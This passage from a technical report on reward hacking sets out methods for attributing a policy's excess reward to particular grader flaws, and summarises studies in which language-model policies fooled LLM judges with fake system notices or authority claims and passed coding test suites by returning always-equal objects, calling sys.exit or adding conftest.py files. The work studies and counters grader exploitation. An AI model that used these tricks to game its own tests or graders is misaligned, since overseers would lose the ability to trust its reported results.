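A third option is to replace the judge with stronger ones. Mahmoud and colleagues, whose medical run appeared earlier, trained policies against one judge and had three leading models from different companies grade the same responses with the same rubric. Their exploitation rate is

(weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

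If the training judge newly credits criteria with weights of 10, 6 and 4, and the whole panel rejects the last two, the rate is 50%.

With the weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, the rate in the science run rose from 63% to 75%. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds because a credit counts as valid if even one panel judge accepts it. They are lower bounds only if the panel never unanimously rejects a credit that the response deserved.

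The exploitation rate counts a wrongly credited criterion only when the credit is new, even if the judge credits it at every checkpoint, so the rate doesn't measure excess points. The overclaim fraction in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) is the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and a stronger judge rejects. It includes old credits, so it is closer to v(N).

A panel also removes the judge's flaws together, to the extent that it removes them, so it can't separate their contributions to the excess. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits by type. In 36% of them the judge had credited a criterion with several requirements when only some were met, in 35% it had treated something unstated as stated, and in 29% it had matched the topic too loosely. The rubric score is a weighted sum, so errors on different criteria add up. But each wrong credit has only one label, even if it took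 two kinds of error to produce it.

This test leaves flaws in the rubric in place, because the panel uses the same rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, panel models preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's on 78.4% when they didn't. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and the trained policy had become more complete but less accurate and much less concise. Using the panel's rubric score as the clean score would count that decline as improvement.

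### How completely a flaw can be closed

Developers can repair some flaws exactly. In *SimHack*, they only need to delete the loophole check from the reward, and in the CHERRL test bed, Wang and colleagues record the planted bonus separately from the clean score. A missing test is also easy to add if someone knows which test is missing.

A learned reward model has no separate part for each flaw. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tried to repair five flaws, including preferences for length, bold text and exclamation marks. They found the neurons whose activity best tracked each feature and held those neurons at their median values. On pairs where the better answer was shorter, the accuracy of the reward model FsfairX went from 77.93% to 78.02%, so most of the length flaw probably remained. A simple length penalty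 raised accuracy on these pairs to 85.12%, but made the model less accurate when the better answer was longer.

Shinoda and colleagues applied five repairs, and one appeared to backfire. On pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs, accuracy fell in both reward models they tested. They suspect that the repairs affect one another, but leave the question to future work. Scoring the same pairs with each of the 32 combinations of repairs would show whether they do.

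An incomplete repair is easy to mistake for masking, since in both cases the repair barely changes the score. Testing the judge on edited answers can help tell them apart. If it still prefers the longer of two otherwise equal answers after the length repair, the flaw is still open. The investigator should run the same check on confident wording and citations, in case the length repair changed how the judge treats them.

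Even if the repairs are perfect, the re-scoring results apply only to the saved answers. Repairing L and C brings the excess on the customer-support answers to zero, but a policy that continues training against the repaired judge will write different answers, and it may exploit a flaw that did not raise the scores of the saved ones.

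## Testing many flaws without testing every combination

The fourteen patterns that Lyu and colleagues studied form 16,384 subsets, including 91 pairs and 364 triples. Their main training runs averaged 4.8 hours on one GPU. Training a policy once against each subset would take about 78,600 GPU-hours, or about nine years on a single GPU. Repeating each run with three random seeds, as they did, would triple that.

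Re-scoring takes far less compute. Lyu and colleagues tested seven judges with fourteen patterns on 471 problems, producing about 46,000 verdicts in roughly 12 hours on a smaller GPU. At that rate, grading 1,000 saved answers with all 16,384 grader versions would take about 4,300 hours, and more with long answers or a large judge.

Statisticians and engineers have several methods that require fewer versions, each of which assumes something about how the flaws combine. Nobody appears to have tried these methods on the flaws of a training grader, so the case for using them there is only theoretical.

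### Fractional designs

A fractional factorial design uses only some of the combinations in a full factorial experiment. Each flaw is open in half of the versions, and this split also holds among the versions where any other given flaw is open and among those where it is closed. To estimate a flaw's effect, the investigator subtracts the mean excess when the flaw is closed from the mean excess when it is open.

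For the customer-support judge, the versions L, C, K and LCK form such a design, with excess values of 10, 10, 0 and 22. L is open in the versions L and LCK, so

effect of L = (10 + 22)/2 − (10 + 0)/2 = 11.

L had an effect of 5 points in the full set of eight versions. The other 6 points come from the interaction between C and K. In this design, C and K have the same setting whenever L is open and different settings whenever L is closed. The effect of opening L therefore can't be separated from the effect of giving C and K the same setting, a problem statisticians call aliasing.

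| Flaw | Estimate from four versions | Effect from all eight | Aliased interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 11 | 5 | C with K, +6 |
| C | 11 | 11 | L with K, 0 |
| K | 1 | 6 | L with C, −5 |

An investigator with only these estimates would rate length as highly as confident wording and dismiss unchecked citations. The other four versions (none, LC, LK and CK) give L an effect of −1, because the interaction is subtracted from L's effect there rather than added to it. Averaging 11 and −1 gives the correct effect of 5, but this requires testing all eight versions.

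The savings are much larger with more flaws. For 14 flaws, 16 versions are enough to separate the main effects from one another, but not from pairwise interactions. With 32 versions, the main effects can also be separated from pairwise interactions, but some of those interactions remain aliased with each other. With 256 versions, the investigator can estimate all 14 main effects and all 91 pairwise interactions if no interaction involves three or more flaws.

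Noise does relatively little harm because every estimate uses every version. If the measured excess of each version has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, an effect estimated from a 16-version design has a standard error of 0.5 points, compared with 1.4 for a leave-one-out difference. Redundancy is more dangerous because three flaws that are each enough to earn the same reward create a three-way interaction, which can distort the estimates for pairs even in the 256-version design.

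An unlisted flaw can completely hide listed ones. Suppose bullet points also make an answer seem thorough, every saved answer has them, and nobody has noticed. The clean score then already includes the 10 points for thoroughness, so opening L or C never appears to earn them. No method can correct this by choosing different versions.

Lyu and colleagues used a related fractional design on trained policies, but they varied how often the policy produced each pattern, not which flaws were open. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the fine-tuning examples. Fourteen patterns at three rates allow 4.8 million combinations. The researchers split the patterns into three groups and rotated the rates across three starting policies, so each pattern had each rate once. Patterns in the same group always shared a rate, which aliases the effects of their rates. The researchers could still tell which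 pattern spread because they had a separate detector for each.

### Testing flaws in groups

*Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) traces the idea to the Second World War, when the US Army was screening conscripts for syphilis. Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood samples from many men and testing the mixture. A negative result clears everyone in the group, while a positive one means that at least one man is infected. To test a grader in the same way, the investigator opens a group of flaws, keeps the rest closed and checks for any excess.

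A counting argument gives the minimum number of tests. Suppose that exactly two of 14 flaws produce an excess. There are 91 possible pairs, and each must produce a different record of results. Six yes-or-no tests have only 2⁶ = 64 possible records, so the investigator needs at least seven tests, which have 128. Seven is also the minimum if the policy exploits zero, one or two flaws, since there are then 106 possible sets. With no limit on the number of exploited flaws, there are 16,384 sets and the minimum is 14 tests, the same number as testing each flaw by itself, so group testing saves work only when the policy exploits few of the flaws.

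The counting argument doesn't guarantee that seven tests are enough, but a simple search needs at most eight. The investigator first opens seven of the 14 flaws. If there is an excess, at least one exploited flaw is among those seven. Otherwise, both are among the other seven. Repeated halving finds one exploited flaw in at most four tests. With that flaw closed, the same search finds the other in at most four more.

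Wrong results raise the minimum. *Non-adaptive probabilistic group testing with noisy measurements* (2011) shows that if each result is wrong with probability q, the lower bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − H(q)), where

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

An error rate of 10% gives a factor of 1.9, which would raise the minimum from 7 tests to about 13.

If flaws K and C are jointly necessary, testing a group that includes K but not C can wrongly rule out K. Redundant flaws don't cause this error, because each produces an excess by itself.

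Blocking is also a problem, because group testing assumes that opening more flaws never hides a signal. The word limit described earlier, for example, keeps a judge from rewarding closing summaries. If the investigator opens seven flaws that include both the word limit and the summary flaw, and the unread text contains no mistakes, there may be no excess. The investigator would then rule out all seven and search the other half for an exploited flaw that isn't there.

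Group-testing researchers call an item that blocks a positive result an inhibitor. In *Non-Adaptive Group Testing with Inhibitors*, Ganesan, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2014) study tests that are positive only if the group contains at least one defective item and no inhibitors. They assign items to groups at random and count how often each item appears in a positive group. They classify items that never appear in one as inhibitors, items that appear in them more often than a set threshold as defective, and the rest as normal. With n items, d defectives and r inhibitors, the number of tests needed grows in proportion to d log n if the inhibitors don't greatly outnumber the defectives, and to (r²/d) log n if they do.

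This fits graders only partly, because an inhibitor in their model suppresses every defective item, while the word limit hides only what comes after the cut-off. Length could still earn its 10 points, so the word limit would appear in some positive groups and be mistaken for a normal item. *A framework for generalized group testing with inhibitors* (2018) describes a broader model, complex group testing, in which a positive result can require several items together. That would suit C and K, but an investigator would have to choose the model before knowing how the flaws combine.

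### Arrays that keep faults apart

Software testers have the same problem when settings cause a failure only in combination. *Locating and Detecting Arrays for Interaction Faults* (Colbourn and McClary, 2009) introduced two kinds of test plan for this problem. Each plan is an array with one row per test and one column per setting. For a grader, each row is a version, each column is a flaw, and each entry shows whether the flaw is "open" or "closed" in that version.

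An interaction is a particular combination of entries, such as "C open and K open". "Word limit closed and summary flaw open" is an interaction too, so arrays can represent blocking, which ordinary group testing can't. A test is positive if its row contains at least one interaction that produces an excess. There are three main kinds of array:

- In a covering array of strength t, every combination of settings of every t flaws appears in at least one row.
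- In a (d, t)-locating array, any two different sets of d interactions, each involving t flaws, appear in different sets of rows.
- In a (d, t)-detecting array, if an interaction is not in a given set of d interactions, at least one row contains it and none of the set.

A covering array shows that a faulty combination exists, but generally not which one it is. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Dougherty, Green and Kim, 2023) reproduces a covering array that covers every pair of settings for 15 factors, each with two settings, in seven rows. Dropping one column leaves a plan for 14 flaws. All the flaws are closed in the first row, and each is open in a different set of four of the remaining six rows. If exactly one flaw produces an excess by itself, the four rows with an excess identify it.

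The difference between locating and detecting matters when the policy exploits more flaws than expected. Suppose four flaws, W, X, Y and Z, could each produce an excess when open. An investigator who expects the policy to exploit only one could use three versions, opening W and Y in the first, X and Y in the second, and Z in the third. Each flaw then has its own pattern of positive results, as a locating array requires. But if the policy exploits both W and X, the first two versions are positive, which is also the pattern for Y alone. The investigator would wrongly conclude that the policy exploits Y and not W or X.

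The following four versions avoid this mistake. The rule is to blame every flaw that is open only in positive versions.

| Version | Open flaws | W exploited | W and Y exploited | W and X exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W, Y | positive | positive | positive |
| 2 | W, Z | positive | positive | positive |
| 3 | X, Y | negative | positive | positive |
| 4 | X, Z | negative | negative | positive |
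| Flaws blamed | | W | W, Y | W, X, Y, Z |

For any two flaws, some version opens one without the other, so W's effect alone can't make an unexploited flaw look exploited. The design guarantees an exact answer only when the policy exploits a single flaw. If the policy exploits both W and X, the rule correctly flags both but also wrongly flags Y and Z.

Jin, Shi and Tsuchiya (2021) show the same contrast for pairs of settings in an online shopping app. The app fails on $50 orders with same-day delivery and on $50 orders paid by Mastercard. With a 17-test locating array, the pattern of failures matches a single faulty pair, a $50 order to a domestic address, so a tester would identify that pair and miss both real faults. With a 24-test detecting array, the tester would find both real faults but also wrongly identify one pair that causes no failures.

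Jin and colleagues also prove that a covering array of strength t + d works as a detecting array for up to d interactions of up to t settings each, so the fractional designs can also serve as detecting arrays. The 32-version design for 14 flaws contains every combination of settings of any three flaws, so its yes-or-no results can identify one exploited flaw or pair. The 256-version design contains every combination of settings of any four flaws, so its results can identify up to two exploited flaws or pairs.

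No array can identify a faulty interaction that contains a smaller faulty one. Jin and Tsuchiya (2018) point out in *Constrained locating arrays for combinatorial interaction testing* that the smaller interaction always masks the larger. This is why the earlier diagnosis of the customer-support judge left out K, even with a complete yes-or-no record.

Noise is a risk because some combinations appear in very few rows. In the seven-row array, 165 of the 420 pairs of settings appear only once, so a single wrong result could wrongly rule out one of them. Dougherty and colleagues therefore build locating arrays in which any two sets of interactions differ in a chosen minimum number of rows. Designing such arrays can take a lot of computation. With 20 factors of three levels each, checking that every two pairs of interactions differ takes more than a trillion comparisons.

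### Flaws that cannot be switched independently

An ordinary array may include versions that developers can't build, because some repairs close more than one flaw. If one new instruction to the judge closes two flaws, both are open in exactly the same versions. Jin and Tsuchiya call faults indistinguishable when no permitted test separates them. The investigator has to treat the two flaws as one or write a repair that closes only one of them.

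The dependence can also run in one direction. Suppose a citation checker needs the whole answer, so closing K also means removing the word limit. The word limit is then open only in versions where K is open too. If opening K by itself produced an excess, no permitted version could show whether the word limit also did. Jin and colleagues define masking as the case where every permitted test that contains one interaction also contains another that causes a failure.

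Constrained locating and detecting arrays use only permitted tests and give the usual guarantees for flaws that those tests can distinguish. With a detecting array, the investigator will blame both a masked flaw and the flaw that masks it, instead of clearing the masked one. If the constraint allows it, closing the masking flaw may then show whether the policy exploits the masked one.

The number of tests depends on how many faults the investigator wants to allow for. Jin and Tsuchiya's example is a mobile phone with five features and seven restrictions on combining them. Five tests can locate one faulty setting, and 12 can locate up to two. If a fault can also be a pair of settings, locating one fault takes 15 tests and locating up to two takes 28.

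### Removing flaws until the excess disappears

Delta debugging chooses each test in the light of earlier results. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, developed it to cut a long input that crashes a program down to the part that matters. On a grader, it would start with every flaw open:

1. Split the open flaws into two groups and grade the answers with only one group open at a time. If either group still produces the excess, discard the other and begin again.
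2. If neither does, split the flaws into smaller groups. Try each group alone, then try leaving out each group in turn, and discard whatever the excess doesn't need.
3. Stop when closing any one of the remaining flaws makes the excess disappear.

Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, an earlier version of the paper, gives a worst case of n² + 3n tests for n elements, which is 238 for 14 flaws. If a single flaw is responsible and every group containing it shows the excess, the search needs at most 2 log₂ n tests, or about eight. In a worked example with eight elements, three of which are needed together to cause the failure, the search takes 19 tests. The search finds a set in which removing any one element makes the failure disappear, although the failure might remain if two were removed at once.

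The result of the search depends on how much of the excess a set of flaws must account for. If any amount is enough, the search on the customer-support judge can stop at L after one test, without examining C or K. If the set must account for all 22 points, L alone fails and C and K together succeed. Neither C nor K is enough alone, so the search ends with {C, K} after four tests and leaves out L.

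An investigator can find redundant flaws by removing what the first search found and searching again. Zeller describes a bug in the GNU C compiler that went away when a tester switched on 31 optimisation options together. The first search took seven tests to find one option that prevented the crash. Zeller removed it from the list and searched again, and found a second option after another seven tests. The other 29 options made no difference. In the same way, an investigator who closes C and K and searches again will find L.

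When one flaw blocks another, a search can identify the wrong one. In the earlier invented pair, A alone gives 6 points, B alone gives 9, and both together give 6 because A blocks B. A search for an excess of at least 6 points can return B, even though B earned nothing while the policy trained with both flaws open.

The search can also end up finding a different problem from the one it started with. When Zeller shortened random inputs that crashed Unix programs, some of them caused a different crash from the original. Requiring the crash to happen at the same point, with the same chain of function calls, prevented this but left longer inputs. For a grader, the investigator could require the excess to appear on the same answers as before. The investigator would also need to repeat the grading, because noise can produce a wrong result, and one wrong result can make the search discard the flaw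 it is meant to find.

### Assuming that few interactions matter

Regression estimates the terms m(T) that add up to the excess, using the size of the excess in every version instead of a yes-or-no result. Ordinary regression needs at least 105 versions to estimate the terms for 14 flaws and their 91 pairs, even if no larger combination matters.

Sparse regression assumes that most of the terms are zero. The lasso, a common method, chooses the terms m(T) that minimise

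sum of squared prediction errors + λ Σ |m(T)|,

where a larger λ pushes more terms to zero. For suitable random selections of versions, the number needed grows roughly as s log(p/s), where p is the number of possible terms and s the number that are not zero. With p = 105 and s = 4, as in the customer-support judge, that is about 13 times a constant that depends on the design and the noise. A few dozen versions would be a reasonable first attempt.

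With too few versions, the simplest explanation can be wrong. Three terms perfectly fit the earlier values of 10, 10, 0 and 22 for L, C, K and LCK: 10 for L, 10 for C and 2 for any one of the pairs. But the judge actually has two pair terms, −10 for L with C and 12 for C with K, which also add up to 2 when all three flaws are open.

Redundancy can also make a simple grader look complicated. Suppose any one of five flaws is enough to earn the same 10 points. Written in terms of which flaws are open, the excess has 31 terms with alternating signs. Written in terms of which are closed, it has only a constant and one other term, because the 10 points disappear only when all five are closed. The reverse is true when all five flaws must be open to earn the points, since the excess then has one term for open flaws but a constant and 31 other terms for closed ones. An investigator who doesn't know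 which case to expect should fit the data both ways.

The lasso's penalty can remove small but real effects along with the noise. If a repair also fixes an unlisted flaw, the regression wrongly attributes that flaw's points to the listed one.

An easy way to check the fitted model is to grade the answers with a grader version left out of the fit. In the example with three terms, the model predicts an excess of 10 or 12 points when C and K are open, depending on which pair receives the 2 points, but the measured excess is 22.

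## Training again with some flaws closed

In a retraining test, the investigator changes which flaws are open, trains the policy again, and sees which flaw it exploits next. This shows how the policy responds to a repair, which re-scoring can't show because it uses existing answers.

Suppose a developer closes C in the customer-support judge. On the saved answers, the excess falls from 22 points to 10. Training then continues with L and K open, and the policy's new answers have an excess of 18. The total change has two parts:

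v_new(LK) − v_old(LCK) = [v_old(LK) − v_old(LCK)] + [v_new(LK) − v_old(LK)] = −12 + 8 = −4.

The saved answers lose 12 points after the repair, which we can measure just by re-scoring them. The policy then regains 8 points by writing different answers, which we can detect only by retraining it.

The result also depends on which policy the new run starts from. Training again from the original starting policy shows whether the reward would have risen without the flaw, while continuing from the trained policy shows how that policy's behavior changes, given what it has already learned.

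### Controls and repeats

A policy keeps changing as it trains, even if no flaw is closed. In the example, a copy of the policy trained for the same number of steps with all three flaws open might have reached an excess of 25. Closing C would then have lowered the excess by 7 points, from 25 to 18, not by 4. Without this control, an investigator may also attribute a change of exploit to the repair when it would have happened anyway.

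The control run has to match the repaired run in everything except the repair, including the order of prompts. In *SimHack*, hacking took nearly twice as long to take over when the prompts were ordered to delay it as it did under four ordinary orders.

Each training run needs to be repeated because two runs can end on different exploits by chance. Suppose a policy is equally likely to learn either of two exploits, and the developer closes a flaw that affects neither. One run with the repair and one without will still end on different exploits half of the time. Three runs of each kind are also too few. If three of the six runs end on each exploit, there is a 2 in 20 chance that all the runs with the repair end on one exploit and all the runs without it end on the other. With four runs of each kind, again split evenly between the exploits, the chance is 2 in 70.

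The timing of hacking also varies between seeds. *SimHack* includes ten runs of a 4-billion-parameter model on each of eight training recipes, with only the random seed changing within a recipe. For five of the runs, the median step at which hacks made up half of the outputs differed from the median for the other five by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for the least predictable recipe. One run took about 49 GPU-hours. Closing each of three flaws in turn and adding a control, with five seeds per condition, would require 20 runs, or about 980 GPU-hours.

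### Predicting the first exploit

A retraining test is more convincing if the investigator predicts its result beforehand. Lyu and colleagues did this for their fourteen judge-fooling patterns. A pattern can gain reward only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it, so they multiplied the two rates to get the pattern's exposure:

exposure = responses per step × propensity × false-positive rate.

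Propensity is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, and the false-positive rate is the share of problems on which the judge wrongly accepts it. Their runs used 256 responses per step. A pattern with a propensity of 1.4% and a false-positive rate of 90% therefore has an exposure of 256 × 0.014 × 0.90, or about 3.2 rewarded responses per step. A pattern with a propensity of 1.9% but a false-positive rate of 30% has an exposure of about 1.5.

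To separate the two factors, they used the rotating design described earlier, known as a Latin square, which changed each pattern's propensity but not the judge's tendency to accept it. The 36 main runs consisted of:

- 24 runs that combined four judges, an easy and a hard set of problems, and three seeds
- 9 runs with three further judges on the hard problems
- 3 control runs whose starting policy had not learned any of the patterns

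The policy came to exploit the grader in 12 runs. It exploited the pattern with the highest exposure first in all 12, which was also the pattern with the highest false-positive rate in 6 runs and the one with the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

Exposure also gave a rough estimate of when exploitation would take hold. If that happens after a fairly constant number of rewarded responses, the waiting time should be inversely proportional to exposure. The fitted curve was close to this, with a waiting time of roughly 280 steps divided by the exposure. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs.

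All 12 cases occurred on hard problems. In a GRPO group of eight where the judge accepts a share q of the responses, an accepted response receives an advantage of

√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

The judges that could be fooled accepted about 20% of early responses to hard problems, which gives an advantage of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted about 64%, and the advantage was only 0.7. Retraining on easier prompts than the original run used could therefore make a serious flaw look harmless.

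### Closing the favourite

Lyu and colleagues then repeated four of the main runs with a rule that rejected every response matching one pattern. The judge graded the rest as before. They call this masking the pattern, though it closes a flaw rather than hiding one from a test. They chose runs in which exposure and the false-positive rate predicted different winners, and recorded the predictions before training.

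In two runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. The pattern that appeared first in the original run appeared first again, so the blocked pattern was not needed to start the exploitation.

In the other two, they blocked the original winner. With one judge, the pattern with the next-highest exposure replaced it, as predicted. With the other, exposure predicted a fake system notice, but the policy learned to claim that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer. The judge accepted the notice on 30% of problems, but it already accepted 26% of the starting policy's ordinary responses, so writing the notice barely beat the group average. A variant of exposure that subtracts this average ranks the notice lower, but it wrongly predicted a third pattern.

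Exposure was therefore right in three of the four runs and the false-positive rate in none. This is modest support for the method, because each condition had only one run. Each repeat used the same starting policy and seed as the original, but the runs diverge as soon as the rule changes one reward.

Blocking the pattern the policy originally settled on delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. Someone who checked only whether exploitation still occurred would conclude that the flaw made no difference. Redundant flaws produce the same result in a leave-one-out test, but here the cause is that the policy could switch from one pattern to another, which doesn't require the patterns to occur in the same response.

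### Why one run can hide flaws

The main runs started from policies fine-tuned on data in which planted patterns had replaced about a quarter of the examples. For a less artificial test, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns in each of six more starting policies. Together, the two patterns made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that one pattern was more common and the other fooled the judge more often. In this table, "authority" is the claim about advanced algorithms, "explanation" is a claim that the answer is correct and provable, "notice" is the fake system notice, and "opener" is "Thought process:".

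| Patterns | Share of responses | Judge accepts | Exposure | First exploited | Exploited later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority / explanation | 2.1% / 0.6% | 61% / 90% | 3.33 / 1.35 | Authority, step 60 | None |
| Authority / explanation | 2.2% / 0.4% | 61% / 90% | 3.37 / 0.89 | Authority, step 50 | Explanation, step 70 |
| "{" / opener | 2.5% / 0.7% | 69% / 86% | 4.33 / 1.46 | "{", step 40 | Opener, step 50 |
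| "{" / opener | 2.6% / 0.6% | 69% / 86% | 4.55 / 1.24 | "{", step 40 | Opener, step 170 |
| Explanation / notice | 1.4% / 1.9% | 90% / 30% | 3.23 / 1.43 | Explanation, step 60 | None |
| Explanation / notice | 1.6% / 2.0% | 90% / 30% | 3.66 / 1.55 | Explanation, step 50 | None |

In all six runs, exposure correctly identified the first pattern the policy exploited. Every onset fell within the predicted range but earlier than the central estimate.

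In three runs, including the two with "{" described earlier, the second pattern later replaced the first. Lyu and colleagues saw six such replacements across the main and blocked runs, and each time the judge accepted the new pattern more often than the old one. Exposure doesn't predict these replacements because it describes only the starting policy.

A training log can show an exploit that was later replaced by another, but not a flaw that the policy never came to exploit. Nine patterns in the main runs had an exposure above 1.92 and still did not take hold, each in a run where a pattern with higher exposure did. An investigator who watched one of those runs from start to finish could easily conclude that the lower-exposure pattern was harmless.

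The first two rows of the table show how much chance can matter. The judge accepted explanations far more often than claims of authority in both runs, but explanations became dominant in only one. In the other, the policy stopped writing explanations before training could reinforce them. To find out what else a policy could exploit, an investigator has to block the dominant exploit and train again, preferably with several seeds.

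### Leaving one exploit open

Lyu and colleagues restarted training from the beginning. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, instead made copies of a policy that was already hacking and trained each one with a different reward. The policy was a 14-billion-parameter coding model, and its grader was an incomplete test suite with three known exploits:

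- returning an object that claims to be equal to anything, so that every comparison with the right answer succeeds
- calling `sys.exit` to end the program before a test can fail
- adding a `conftest.py` file, which the testing tool loads automatically, to change how the tests run

They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on this suite but less than 10% on a complete one. Hacking became sustained at about step 164, when hacks first made up at least 25% of outputs in two consecutive evaluations. They made the copies at about step 180, when 40% of outputs were hacks. One copy continued with the original grader as a control. Three others each trained with two exploits closed and one open, without any notice of the change.

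| Exploit left open | Share of outputs using it after 60 steps |
|---|---|
| Always-equal object | 61% |
| `conftest.py` | 54% |
| `sys.exit` | 49% |

In each of these branches, the open exploit accounted for 85% to 91% of all hacks. Dividing the shares by those percentages gives total hack rates of roughly 54% to 72%. The original grader's hack rate levelled off near 65%, so closing two of the three exploits did little to reduce hacking.

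Beigi and colleagues call these branches "leave-one-out" because the repair leaves out one exploit. In this report's terms, they are add-one-in tests followed by training. If each hacked program at step 180 relied on a single exploit, re-scoring the programs with one exploit closed would have removed only those that used it, and the three flaws would have looked additive. But after 60 more steps of training, any one flaw was enough to sustain most of the hacking, so the flaws behaved more like redundant ones.

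This difference affects which repair looks worthwhile. Closing the most common exploit might remove more than half of the excess on saved outputs but hardly any after retraining.

### Training on a clean grader, then reopening the flaws

Another copy trained on the complete test suite, which closed all three exploits and the gaps between tests. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. After 80 steps, Beigi and colleagues switched this policy back to the original grader. Sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to emerge in the original run.

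They attribute the quick return to a learned ability, which they call PRIME, to judge whether a program is correct, predict whether the grader will accept it, and find a way to exploit the difference. To measure it, they showed the policy a fixed set of hacked programs, asked about each point, and recorded how often its answers were clear on all three. This score passed 0.35 about 40 steps before hacking became sustained in the original run. It stayed near 0.73 while the complete suite suppressed the hacks. Random rewards lowered it to about 0.15.

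The rapid return may have a simpler explanation. A policy that still hacks in 3% of its outputs already produces examples for the flawed grader to reward, and Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation take hold within 40 to 60 steps from similar starting rates. The 164 steps also include the time an ordinary coding model needed to first come across the exploits. A better comparison would be a policy that was trained on the complete suite from the start, never learned to hack, and was then trained with the original grader.

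Beigi and colleagues also tested the ability by changing the policy's activations. For each of the ability's three parts, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activations on low-scoring examples from the average on high-scoring ones. They then removed all three directions from the activations while the policy ran. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions. Accuracy on coding tasks with no grader to exploit fell only from 61% to 59%.

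This is good evidence that the policy uses these directions when it hacks. But it doesn't help divide the excess among the three exploits, because the intervention suppresses a general ability rather than the use of one flaw. The intervention also reduced the number of partly correct programs that passed the flawed tests, and increased ordinary failures. Beigi and colleagues do not recommend it as a clean remedy.

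The result with the complete test suite is the more practical warning for a developer. Re-scoring the policy's outputs after those 80 steps would have shown almost no excess, but reopening the same flaws would have brought the excess back within a few dozen steps.

### Patching one loophole after another

Developers rarely know every flaw in advance, so they often patch whatever the policy exploits and resume training. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) automated this cycle in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated institutions, such as an airline's ticket rules or the law on drug patents, and rewarded a policy for plans that scored well under the rules. After each training iteration, a language model turned every successful loophole into a written patch and added it to the rules in the policy's prompt. Plans that broke a patch then received no reward.

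Training helped the policy find loopholes. In the 32 institutions based on real regulations, the trained policy rediscovered 61.25% of the loopholes that authorities had later closed. The same model found 42.81% when the researchers showed it the growing list of patches but did not update its weights.

They continued the cycle for 100 iterations in five of these institutions.

| Institution | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Final pass rate | Historical amendments matched |
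|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 46 | 42 | 0% | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 17% | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 0% | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 0% | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 0% | 80% |

The number of loopholes isn't a reliable count of flaws. In Liu and colleagues' study, for example, the 65 airline loopholes covered only seven of the ten historical amendments. They also found that many patches addressed the wording of a plan but not the underlying mechanism. In the drug-patent and credit-card institutions, the policy adapted its wording to the patches and kept the same basic exploit. If a patch fails to close a flaw, the next "new" loophole may be the old one described differently.

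A low final pass rate is weak evidence that patching eventually worked. The training set-up sampled six plans per iteration, so 17% corresponds to one passing plan and 0% to none. A sample of six with no successes is compatible with a true rate of nearly 40%. The growing list of patches could also have become so restrictive that it rejected honest plans.

Patching whole plans also makes attribution harder when a plan uses several flaws. One airline plan combined travelling with hand luggage only, a comparison of fuel surcharges, advice not to link a frequent-flyer account, and hidden-city tickets, where a traveller books a cheaper connecting flight and leaves at the connection. It matched nine of the ten historical amendments. An investigator can't tell which parts earned the plan's score from the score itself or from a patch that rejects the whole plan. They could find out by scoring the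 plan with each amendment added separately and in combination, before training continues.

### Practice on one exploit can raise another

A policy may be more likely to exploit one flaw because training rewarded it for exploiting a different one. The AI research group EleutherAI tested this in *Investigating reward hacking*, using 26 types of coding exploit. It first tried reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, but they were very slow to learn to hack unless the prompt asked them to. It then switched to supervised fine-tuning, training the models to imitate examples of 13 exploit types before giving them problems with the other 13.

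After fine-tuning, GPT-OSS 20b and Qwen 3 32B had both become able to use new exploits. When asked to look for them, each model used about 35%. Without that request, GPT-OSS used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

In a follow-up, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20b on one set of exploits and measured how often it used others. That rate rose from about 0.03% at the first checkpoint to 61% at the last. Two control models, fine-tuned on ordinary data and on data showing other kinds of misbehaviour, never passed 10% on any exploit type, so fine-tuning in general doesn't explain the increase. The write-up is inconsistent about the training data. It describes the tested exploits as new to the model, but one passage lists the test problems as the training set, which would make the 61% much less surprising.

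The problems also contained hints that let the models work out each exploit. The models may have learned to look for such hints and act on them, and this habit might transfer less well when the prompt contains no hints about the grader's flaws.

Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of coding environments with exploitable graders. Both models then hacked held-out environments with a different structure.

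In a retraining test, exposure measured at the start can become out of date. Rewarding one exploit may raise the policy's propensity for another, even if the second flaw has been closed throughout. If someone later opens that flaw, the policy may exploit it almost at once.

### Was the new flaw in use before?

When a developer closes flaw A and the policy moves to flaw B, the move alone doesn't show that the policy was already exploiting B and that A had concealed this.

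Imagine two policies trained against a pass/fail grader, each with hacks in 40% of its outputs and only one exploit per hack.

| | Uses A before the repair | Uses B before the repair | Uses B after retraining with A closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 38% | 2% | 50% |
| Policy 2 | 20% | 20% | 50% |

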